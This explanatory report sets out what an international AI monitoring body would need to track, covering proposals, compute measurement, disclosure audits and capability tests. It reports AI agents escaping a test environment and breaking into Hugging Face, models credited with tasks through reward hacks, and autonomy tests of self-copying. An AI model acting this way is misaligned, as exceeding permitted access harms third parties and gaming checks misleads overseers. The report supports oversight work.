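# What an international body would need to know to monitor AI development and find gaps in oversight

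## What a monitoring body for AI would do, and what exists today

A monitoring body for AI would be an international institution that collects and assesses information about AI and alerts states when something needs their attention. No such institution exists yet. On 3 December 2026, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, told reporters that the world needed a global AI safety board very soon (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*).

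The case for a monitoring body starts from the fact that AI companies release markedly more capable models within months, while laws take years. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and gained the power to enforce its rules for general-purpose models only in August 2026. Some of the people leading AI development now say its pace worries them. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has called on developers to slow down until safety work and independent oversight can catch up. According to *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have backed the idea but have not helped work out the details.

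Slow lawmaking would matter less if governments could anticipate developments in AI. Mostly they can't, because a few companies hold the most useful information and employ most of the people who can interpret it.

An oversight gap is the difference between how much oversight an activity needs and how much it gets. If a swimming pool admits twice as many swimmers but still has only one lifeguard, it opens an oversight gap, even if nobody gets into trouble. AI needs more oversight as the speed, stakes and error rate of its work increase. How much it gets depends on the people, expertise, tools and powers available to check that work.

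### From training to release

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time, so last year's frontier model may be ordinary today. Most companies that build frontier models are in the United States or China.

During training, software runs a model on enormous quantities of text and other data and gradually adjusts the numbers inside it, called weights, until its output improves. The weights are stored in files, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model, which is why some companies guard their weights closely while others publish them for anyone to use. The computing work used to train or run a model is called compute. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, or in chip-hours.

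At some point the company runs evaluations, which are structured tests of what the model can do or tends to do. An evaluation might test whether the model can break into a protected computer network, or whether it follows instructions when it has a reason not to. By then the company's staff may already be using the model, which is called internal deployment when the model has not been released to the public.

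Outsiders usually first see a model at release, the last of these stages, and much can happen before then. In July 2026 OpenAI was internally testing the hacking skills of AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out long chains of actions with software tools, without all the safeguards in its released products. The agents got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (etavaci, 2026) reports that OpenAI halted the tests on 19 July after a security alert, traced the connection to the break-in the next day and made it public on 21 July. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, took until 26 August to describe what the agents had been doing. About 1,200 agents had joined an unauthorised message board, and about 700 took part in the attack.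 The researchers warned that they had covered only a limited period and could not be sure they had found everything.

The disclosure came quickly, two days after the halt. But a monitoring body that watched only released products would have had nothing to examine until the agents were already on someone else's servers.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

The break-in helped prompt a diplomatic appeal two months later. On 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly, the prime minister of Norway and the president of Finland launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The appeal, published by the Finnish president, is about a page long and contains three requests.

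1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, by qualified evaluators with enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region can draw on scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
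3. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an international institution. It would set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI models cross capability thresholds.

The text is not binding, and its third request, to "explore" an institution, is the most tentative. The signatories also did not specify which capabilities count, who measures them, or who declares that a model has crossed the line, though a negotiator would ask about these first.

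Twenty-two leaders signed at the launch, from 20 countries and the European Commission. By 25 September etavaci counted 26 countries, including France, which had joined two days earlier, and the Call remains open to others. The United States, China and the United Kingdom were missing. Italy and Poland were too, because the signature of the Commission's president does not commit individual EU members. A few days before, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, had also listed Japan and India among the absent AI powers. Britain and Japan signed Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), a November statement that mentions the Call with approval, so their earlier absence probably doesn't mean they oppose the whole idea.

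The American absence looks more deliberate than China's. The US government sees no need for global controls, whereas China does not oppose international oversight within the UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). A host state is the state whose law governs an AI company or the data centre it uses. Because neither the US nor China has promised anything, and one of them is the host state for most frontier companies, their absence directly affects the information a monitoring body could get.

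Even so, the three functions are the closest thing to a mandate that a sizeable group of governments has put in writing. They require quite different kinds of knowledge.

### What each function requires

Setting standards is the least demanding task. A standard might specify which tests a company must run before release, or what it must report after an accident. To write one, the body would need to know what companies already do, what has gone wrong, and which evaluation methods give the same result when a different team repeats them. Most of this information can be several months old and still be useful. Companies might share a fair amount of it voluntarily, because a common standard binds their rivals too.

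Verification means checking whether a claim is true. Suppose a company reports that it ran the required tests on a new model before its staff began using it. A checker would want the test results, access to the model to repeat some of the tests, and at least some evidence that the company did not produce itself. Completeness is the hardest thing to establish. A company could report honestly on three models and leave out a fourth, and testing the three would not reveal the omission, however carefully it was done. The checker needs independent evidence of the fourth model, which might come from records of chip use or from an employee willing to talk.

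Convening states is more time-sensitive than the other functions. Governments would have to agree beforehand on a trigger, the level of a measured capability at which they must meet. The capability might be carrying out a damaging cyberattack without human help. It has to be measured quickly, because a model may reach the level inside the company well before release. The measurement also has to withstand challenge, since any state that dislikes the meeting will dispute the result. If governments set the level too high, they will meet only after the damage, but if they set it too low, they will meet so often that they soon stop sending senior officials.

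The first two requests in the Call would generate some of this information. But the first gives access to evaluators, and the second relies on governments and regional organisations to share incident reports. As written, the Call gives the proposed institution no way to collect information itself, so it would know only what others chose to pass on.

### Two earlier proposals

Before this diplomacy began, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) urged governments, in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, to build a permanent capacity to measure AI from the outside. They pointed out that governments used inflation figures to manage the economy and traffic data to plan roads, but learned about AI by occasionally convening experts. This was too slow to catch facial recognition or deepfakes before they spread.

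Whittlestone and Clark distinguished measurement, which means gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, from monitoring, which means repeating the measurement over time to detect changes. In 2018 a project named Gender Shades tested commercial facial analysis systems and found that they worked less consistently for people of some genders and skin types. A year later the US standards agency, NIST, tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and also found large disparities. Both were one-time audits. A government that kept running such tests would know whether the disparities were shrinking, and would give companies a reason to shrink them. Whittlestone and Clark also wanted governments to compare trends. For example, if AI tools for attacking computer systems were advancing much faster than tools for defending them, governments would have a reason to put money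 into defence.

They thought most of the data was already available in benchmark scores, research papers and products on sale. Under their plan, governments would see no more of a company's systems than an ordinary customer could. That limit made the proposal easier to accept in 2021, but it is now the plan's weakest part, because ordinary customers can't see how companies use AI internally. Their forecast of what would happen if governments did nothing has proved more accurate. They expected the gap in knowledge between governments and companies to widen, and unpleasant surprises to lead to hurried lawmaking. Governments have since acted, including by founding public institutes to test AI models, but the gap remains. Tony Oweke, a former digital adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped to bring about the UN's new AI bodies, described it to Stokel-Walker in September 2026 as an asymmetry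 of expertise between the companies and those who are supposed to keep them in check.

Mulgan, Malone and colleagues (2023), in *The Case for a Global AI Observatory (GAIO), 2023*, carried the idea to the international level. Their model was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that has summarised climate science for governments since 1988. The observatory would have six jobs:

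- keep a standardised global database of AI incidents
- keep a register of the AI systems with the largest social and economic effects, ideally with rules for access to the models
- pool figures on spending, location and use
- run working groups on the effects of AI on areas such as jobs, education and health care
- draft model laws for governments to adapt
- publish an annual report with forecasts, mainly about technologies two or three years away

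It would have to work far faster than the IPCC, and it might encourage whistleblowers with incentives like those the US government offers.

Monitoring AI is harder than the comparison with climate science suggests. Anyone with the right instrument can measure carbon dioxide in the air without a company's cooperation, but companies keep much of the most important AI work secret. Mulgan and colleagues knew this, but apart from whistleblowers and the access rules they hoped for, they proposed few ways to find out about that work. Their observatory would have served the first of the three functions well and the second in part, but it had no way to raise an alarm. They wanted it to stick to facts and analysis and leave prescription to governments, and an annual report is too slow to alert states when a model crosses a threshold.

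### Who can make a company answer

Several organisations already do parts of this work.

- The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly established in August 2025, assesses evidence for governments and has presented its first report.
- The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the Assembly established alongside it, is a forum for states, and delegations from 163 countries came to its first meeting in Geneva in July 2026.
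- The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science links the government institutes that test AI models and helps them to compare methods.
- The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, gathers data on national AI policies and trends.
- The EU AI Office, a part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act.
- The World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in July 2025 with Shanghai as its seat, is meant as a place for states to cooperate on AI development and rules.

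Only the EU AI Office can compel a company to hand over information. Under the AI Act, the Commission may demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model, and fine a provider that refuses or gives misleading answers. The UN panel and the Dialogue are based on General Assembly resolutions, which place no legal duty on private companies. Oweke told Stokel-Walker that the review at which states could give the two bodies "more teeth" will not happen until 2027 or 2028. The OECD relies on what governments and companies choose to report. The network of institutes has no legal authority, so each institute can demand only what its national law allows. China proposed its organisation as a means of cooperation, without powers of inspection.

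The European power applies only to models that companies place on the EU market, so it is doubtful that it covers a model used purely internally in California or Hangzhou. Confidentiality rules in the same Act also limit what the Commission could pass on to an international body. For now, a worldwide monitoring body would therefore have to rely on published material, voluntary disclosure and whatever its member states were able and willing to share.

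### Four tests for an indicator

Because these sources are so limited, the choice of what to track matters a great deal. An indicator is a quantity that someone measures repeatedly in the same way to show change. Its usefulness to a monitoring body would depend on what it shows, how late the data arrives, who holds the data, and how it can mislead.

At a swimming pool, the number of swimmers per lifeguard is a leading indicator because it changes before the risk it tracks. The number of rescues is a lagging indicator, which changes only after the risk has appeared. Lagging indicators tend to be firmer evidence because they record something that has happened, but a monitoring body that waited for them would always be late.

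The count of published research papers on a topic, one of the measures that Whittlestone and Clark recommended, shows how the tests work together. It shows where researchers are putting their attention, but not what AI systems can do. Papers appear months after the work is done, though often before any product. Much of the measure's appeal is that anybody can collect it without a company's permission. It misleads when companies stop publishing, because the count can fall either when a line of research dries up or when it works so well that companies keep the results to themselves.

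## Measuring computing power: chips, training runs and how compute is used

Compute is easier to count than anything else that goes into an AI model because it comes from chips, which are physical objects. Chips cost thousands of dollars each, use a lot of power and come from very few factories. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Data and algorithms are harder to count because a company can copy them in seconds and hide them on a laptop.

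*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) lists other reasons for regulators to use compute as a measure. Nobody can train a model without it, the quantity is objective, a company can estimate it before training starts, and a checker can verify it afterwards. A frontier training run also costs millions of dollars, so a rule that applies only above a certain amount of compute exempts universities and small companies. The advance estimate matters most for a monitoring body, because a company has to secure the chips before it has a model that anyone could test.

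A monitoring body could measure how many chips exist, how much compute went into one model, or how a company divides its compute among different kinds of work. The number of chips is the easiest to measure, but how a company divides its compute would be the most informative.

### Counting chips and finding them

Chips need to be counted in a common unit because one new chip can do the work of several old ones. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database from a research nonprofit that tracks the inputs to AI, uses the H100-equivalent (H100e), based on Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. To convert another chip, Epoch's researchers divide its peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, for example, count as about 2.3 million H100e.

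Chip companies rarely publish exact sales, so Epoch AI estimates them from company accounts. Nvidia, the largest seller, reports its revenue from AI computing hardware every quarter. Epoch splits that revenue among chip models, mostly using remarks from earnings calls, and divides each chip's share by its estimated price. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later said that outside China the company had shipped 4 million Hopper-generation chips (which include the H100) and 3 million of their successor, Blackwell, through October 2025. Epoch had estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million.

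Those errors, about 8% and 15%, are for the company that discloses the most. Epoch's researchers are least confident in their figures for Amazon's chips, which rest on indirect evidence. Across all the chip makers, most of their 90% intervals (ranges they give a 90% chance of containing the true value) span about a factor of two.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that chips with the computing power of about 20 million H100 equivalents had been sold worldwide by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were running. The gap reflects an assumption that chips take three months to go from sale to operation. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates that the total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, or roughly 35% every three months, so a figure that is three months old is about 25% too low. Growth in new sales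 has slowed somewhat since a surge in 2023. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, by You, estimates that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

Customs records help show where the chips went. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. That is a ratio of about seven to one. Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) puts it at nine to one.

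Smuggling probably accounts for much of the uncertainty. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, and Epoch AI's researchers estimate that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e through 2025. Their median, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in China. The uncertainty about smuggling alone means China's total could be anywhere from about 1.6 to 2.9 million H100e. The evidence is patchy. Some of it comes from mismatched trade statistics. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Some comes from reporters who traced diverted shipments or found chips on sale in Chinese markets, and Epoch AI warns that the same chips may well appear in both kinds of report. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, also found cases of diversion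 in six months of government records and concluded that its count almost certainly understated the volume.

The Federal Reserve (2026) had the same problem when its staff charted the world's AI computing clusters. They treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds and left China out of their chart of planned clusters because too little information was available. A monitoring body that relied on public sources would know American computing capacity fairly well but Chinese capacity poorly, which would be a problem if it had to appear impartial.

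Who owns compute is also a poor guide to who uses it. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle hold about 71% of the world's AI compute, but they rent much of it out, and OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of what they use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates how much compute the leading American developers had available.

| Developer | End of 2024 (H100e) | End of 2025 (H100e) | 90% interval, end of 2025 |
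|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million |

The five add up to about 6 million H100e, well under half of the 16 million in operation. Much of the rest runs systems such as advertising and recommendations, or serves cloud customers of every size. The total stock is therefore a reasonable measure of the industry's capacity but a weak measure of what frontier developers are doing. The intervals are widest for Google and Meta because nobody outside those companies knows how they divide their chips between frontier AI and their other business.

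### The compute of a training run

There are two standard ways to estimate how much compute went into a model. One starts from the model itself:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the word fragments that software splits the training text into. For each token, the chips perform two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust each parameter takes roughly four more, for a total of roughly six operations per parameter per token. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only these active parameters count in the calculation. Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³, or 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

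The other estimate starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that chips reach in practice. It is below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. If a company runs 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, at 40% utilisation for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), the run uses about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

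The company knows all of these numbers. Outsiders seldom know the parameters and tokens, but they can sometimes estimate the number of chips and the training time, and then use the hardware formula to check what a company declares. If a company reported a run of 10²⁵ FLOP but had kept 100,000 chips busy for three months, the formula would give a figure about thirty times higher, and the company would have to explain the difference.

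The check is rough because an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit numbers, so a checker who guesses the wrong format will be off by a factor of two. The formats also differ in how useful they are for training, but the database behind Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* counts operations without adjusting for this.

That database, which Epoch maintains, covers 1,102 notable models. In a post of 2 December 2026, Our World in Data reported that the training compute of such models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has the highest estimate, at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. About half of the models have no compute estimate, and many of those are the newest leading models, which a monitoring body would most want to know about.

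Some laws already use training compute to decide which models to cover. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, and the provider must then notify the Commission. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in 2027, also uses 10²⁶. The first worked example, at 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would fall under the European rule but not the American ones. The second would fall under all three, and GPT-6 Astra exceeds the American threshold by a factor of nine.

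A threshold also needs rules for what to count. For example, developers often use one model to write training material for another, and generating it also uses compute. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, warn that such ambiguities could create loopholes, and propose seven principles for an accounting standard. One of their aims is to avoid discouraging companies from reducing risks. If safety training counted towards the threshold, a company just below it would have a reason to do less of it. A common standard would matter even more internationally, because a monitoring body could not compare figures that companies in different countries had calculated differently.

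### How a fixed threshold loses its meaning

Better methods let developers reach the same performance with less compute. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. A capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ in a year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. By then, a new model with that capability would be far below California's threshold and barely above the European one, though it would be just as dangerous.

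Threefold is close to the best-known measurement. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues studied language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction each year. Their 95% interval for the halving time ran from 5 to 14 months. After two years, then, the performance that once took 10²⁶ could take anywhere from 3.6 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁵, and at the low end the European rule would not cover the model either. The measurement also predates most current training methods, so today's rate could be quite different.

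Lowering the threshold every year to keep up with a particular capability would be an easy remedy, but it would cover more and more developers, including some of the universities and small companies that the threshold was meant to spare. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* distinguishes two results of cheaper training. More developers can reach a given level of performance, and every developer can reach a higher level with the same budget. Companies with the most compute therefore tend to discover new capabilities first, and others follow later. If regulators instead raised the threshold to follow the frontier, they would cover only a few companies and lose sight of capabilities that had become cheap to develop.

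These are different jobs, and I doubt that one number can do both.

A monitoring body could set a compute threshold that moves with the frontier to identify which models to examine first, and rely on capability tests for models below it.

### What training compute leaves out

The formula with the factor of six estimates the compute used in training a model on text. Developers now also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, software grades the attempts, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. Much of the compute goes into generating the attempts, and a checker who counted only the training text would miss it. California's definition includes reinforcement learning and later fine-tuning, so the difficulty there is measuring the compute they use.

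Compute used to run a model is harder to account for. A model can often solve a harder problem if it works for longer or if many copies try at once, and neither changes the training compute figure. A model might therefore be dangerous only when it is run with a lot of compute. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* warns that a rapid increase in this use of compute could undermine rules that rely on training compute.

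Distillation means training one model (the student) on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher). The student can gain much of the teacher's ability with a fraction of the compute. Training a student with 20 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about an eighth of the European threshold, even if training the teacher took hundreds of times as much. Unless the rules count some of the teacher's compute, they will treat the student as a small model.

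### How a company divides its compute

An observer can learn little about what a company is doing from its total computing power. Epoch estimates that about half of OpenAI's spending on compute in 2025 went to research and development. If that share rose sharply while the number of chips stayed the same, the company might be building its next models faster or handing more of its research to AI.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 17 November 2026) sets out the most detailed plan for determining these shares. It proposes slowing AI development by moving compute from research to other uses, which it calls pacing. The first half of the plan, verified disclosures of how compute is allocated, would be useful to a monitoring body whether or not anyone slowed down.

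A company would begin by keeping a database of every job run on its chips. Each entry would record the chip-hours, the type of chip, the time and who ran the job. For a research job, the entry would also include the code, the datasets and links to any further jobs or AI agents that the job started. When the company runs a model for a customer or its own staff, the entry would include the model's name, the number of tokens and whether the output will be used in training. It would also include a transcript, unless the company has agreed to keep none of the customer's data.

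Next, people and AI classifiers sort the jobs into those that advance capabilities and those that don't. Dean and Larsen define the first category broadly, to include experiments to improve algorithms, data preparation, training more capable models, and any internal use of AI that supports these. Work that improves both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities work. They concede that the category is hard to define precisely, but argue that the exact boundary matters little as long as nobody can make large capability gains with compute classified as outside it. Chips that are switched off, broken or waiting for installation go into a separate category for idle compute.

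The company must also convert its different chips into a single unit such as the H100e, and the choice of conversion can change each use's share of the total. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year in which raw 8-bit compute grew only 2.6-fold, because newer chips are especially good at running models. If a company served customers on its newest chips and did research on older ones, converting by raw operations would make its research share look larger than converting by useful output would. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the conversion ratios they use.

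Finally, the company publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor checks them. The disclosure would describe the method, estimate the error rate and list any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. Larsen and Dean (2026) give two examples, one of a company working at full speed and one after a shift away from capabilities research. The figures below follow the version they posted on the blog of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

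| Use of compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers, not used for training | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, output used for training | 2% | 1% |
| Safeguard classifiers (software that watches for misuse) | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Other research and development | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Output that feeds back into training counts towards capabilities, so the totals to compare are 66% and 20%. The 1% in the second example is what remains after the other shares. The figures are illustrative, and no company has published a breakdown in this form.

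The disclosure would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If a company had mislabelled 10% of the compute outside that category, the sample would have a 96% chance of including at least one mislabelled project. If it had mislabelled 2%, the chance would be 45% for one disclosure but more than 90% over four, provided the company drew a fresh sample each time. A reader would still have to recognise that the project was mislabelled from the company's own description.

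Dean and Larsen acknowledge that companies could game a system that relies on logging alone. A company under pressure could mislabel work or leave some of it out, and staff might do so without the leadership knowing. Dean and Larsen argue that additional auditing could limit the error to about 6% even if a company tried hard to cheat. Nobody has tested that estimate on a real company, and they write that they published quickly and aren't very confident in any one detail.

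Even 6% is a lot of compute at this scale. If it means 6% of a company's total, it comes to about 104,000 H100e for OpenAI at the end of 2025. That is roughly the size of the cluster in the worked example above, which could complete a training run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, three times California's threshold, in 90 days. A disclosure this accurate would reveal a change in a company's priorities, but it could not rule out a secret training run of that size.

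An earlier proposal avoids some of the sorting. In August, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggested that companies spend, for example, at least 70% of their compute on serving customers and 25% on safety research. A company would publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share, so it would gain little from hiding capabilities work there, and auditors would not have to judge whether a project was really about safety. The drawbacks are that companies would have to give away research and that some safety work may be unwise to publish.

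### Checking declared compute from outside

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) points out that an auditor of these disclosures must establish both that the compute they can see follows the declared split and that there is no other compute they can't see. Only someone with access to the company can check the split, but outsiders can help look for unseen compute because data centres are hard to hide.

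Epoch AI finds AI data centres through news reports, company announcements and satellite images. AI chips produce so much heat that most of the cooling equipment has to be outside or on the roof, where its fans are visible from above. Rows of backup generators and a nearby electrical substation help distinguish a data centre from a warehouse. Local permits often state the number of generators and how much power each can supply.

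Epoch's researchers use the cooling equipment to estimate how much power the computers draw, then use that figure to estimate how much compute the chips provide. For example, at a Google site in Omaha they counted seven cooling towers on one building, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Their model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matched the figure in a permit. The amount of compute per megawatt depends on the type of chip. By Epoch's figures for power per chip, 100 megawatts would supply about 69,000 H100e if the building held H100s, but about 121,000 if it held the newer GB200s. When the researchers don't know the type, they infer it from what the company was buying at the time.

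They think 80% of their power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, but some errors have been larger. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. Combining several sources gives better estimates. For OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, six separate estimates fell between 139 and 190 megawatts per building.

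A monitoring body can use satellites without the host state's permission, and they give early warning because construction is visible long before the chips arrive. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, and that the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch's researchers have also used satellite images in China, where they estimated that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest site in the world.

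But they miss a lot of compute. On 3 December 2026, Epoch's researchers estimated that their database covered 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Most of its sites are in the United States. Data centres under 100 megawatts are easy to overlook, and Amazon's standard design has no obvious outdoor fans, though one building can hold tens of thousands of chips. The images also don't show who is using the chips, and rental contracts are often secret.

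A monitoring body would also need its own image analysts, or a contract with someone who has them, to use the method. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch's published account does not explain in detail how to analyse the images, and that the research firm SemiAnalysis sells its model privately.

Financial records can also be used to estimate these totals. OpenAI disclosed that it used 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, from which Epoch's researchers derived their figure of 1.74 million H100e. When they started instead from the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing that year, they got 1.64 million. The evidence for Anthropic is less consistent. In a leaked memo, OpenAI, a rival and so not a neutral source, put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. That is about three-quarters of OpenAI's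 capacity, but Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing. Cheaper chips or growth late in the year could explain the difference, but Epoch's researchers have not determined the cause.

These methods could catch only a large understatement of a company's computing power. Suppose that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100e and declared half of that, 870,000. The declaration would fall well below Epoch's 90% interval, which starts at 1.25 million, and a monitoring body would have good grounds to ask questions. A declaration of 1.4 million would look plausible because it is above that lower bound, even though it would leave out 340,000 H100e.

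## Measuring what models can do

A company's compute shows how much it could build, but not whether its newest model can break into a hospital's network. Finding that out requires a capability evaluation, in which someone gives the model that task, or one close to it, and sees how far it gets.

### From a set of tasks to a score

For example, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR's researchers test a model on tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can mark automatically. They first connect the model to a scaffold, a program that lets it use tools and shows it the result of each action. They use a small practice set of tasks to choose the scaffold that suits the model and to fix faults that would make it fail for trivial reasons. Then they run the model six times on every task in a separate, larger set,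 about 1,000 runs in all, with a limit on time and tokens.

Before publishing results, the evaluators check for reward hacks, in which a model is credited with completing a task it didn't actually do. Software flags suspicious runs, and several people review them. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

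The runs should take about a day, but the software breaks or a task turns out to be faulty, so the whole evaluation takes at least a week or two. Evaluators don't always have that long. *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, 2026) reports that some testers said they were getting far less time with models before release.

### Why a general score is not enough

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into one number. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports overall scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol. On software engineering tests alone, Fable 5.1 leads Astra by 167 to 164. A monitoring body could use the overall index to see whether progress across the field is speeding up, but would learn little from it about whether any of these models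 could help somebody attack a hospital.

Dangerous-capability tests measure specific abilities. For cyberattacks, evaluators can build a practice network and ask the model to break in. For biology, evaluators cannot responsibly ask for a working pathogen, so they ask the model to plan or troubleshoot difficult laboratory work and compare its answers with those of experts. This tests the model's knowledge, but not whether a novice could follow its advice in a laboratory. Autonomy tests measure abilities that would help a model operate outside its developer's control, such as copying itself to another computer. A model can be strong in one of these areas and weak in another, so a monitoring body would need to track each one separately.

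Support for such tests extends to China. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference with contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei, calls for dangerous-capability tests before deployment wherever the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. It also assesses 24 countries and finds most of them weaker at technical evaluation than at setting up institutions. Many members of a monitoring body would therefore depend on tests run by others.

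### The task-completion time horizon

METR's time horizon expresses capability in a unit non-specialists can picture. It is the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

For most tasks, METR gets the human times by hiring people to do the work. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, receive generally the same instructions and tools as the model, and try to finish as fast as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the effect of one very slow attempt. If three people take one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours. For tasks without reliable human times, METR uses an expert's estimate.

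METR then fits a curve to each model's results. One way to write it is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a human takes to complete a task, h is the 50% horizon, and b determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Suppose the best fit gives h = 40 hours and b = 1. The model then has a 50% chance of completing a 40-hour task and a 20% chance of completing a 160-hour task. It has an 80% chance of completing a 10-hour task, so its 80% horizon is 10 hours.

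These horizons are averages over different tasks. GPT-5, for example, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and got mixed results across runs on the rest.

The relevant horizon depends on the risk. An attacker who can try many times needs to succeed only once, so even a 50% horizon may understate the danger. A company that wants to leave a model in charge of its security needs far more than 80% reliability. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

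METR first estimated in March 2025 that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown 3.3-fold a year. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) used a larger set of tasks and put the doubling time since 2023 at about 131 days, or nearly sevenfold growth a year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements on 20 November. According to the summary in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, have a horizon of about a working week, and the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold a year.

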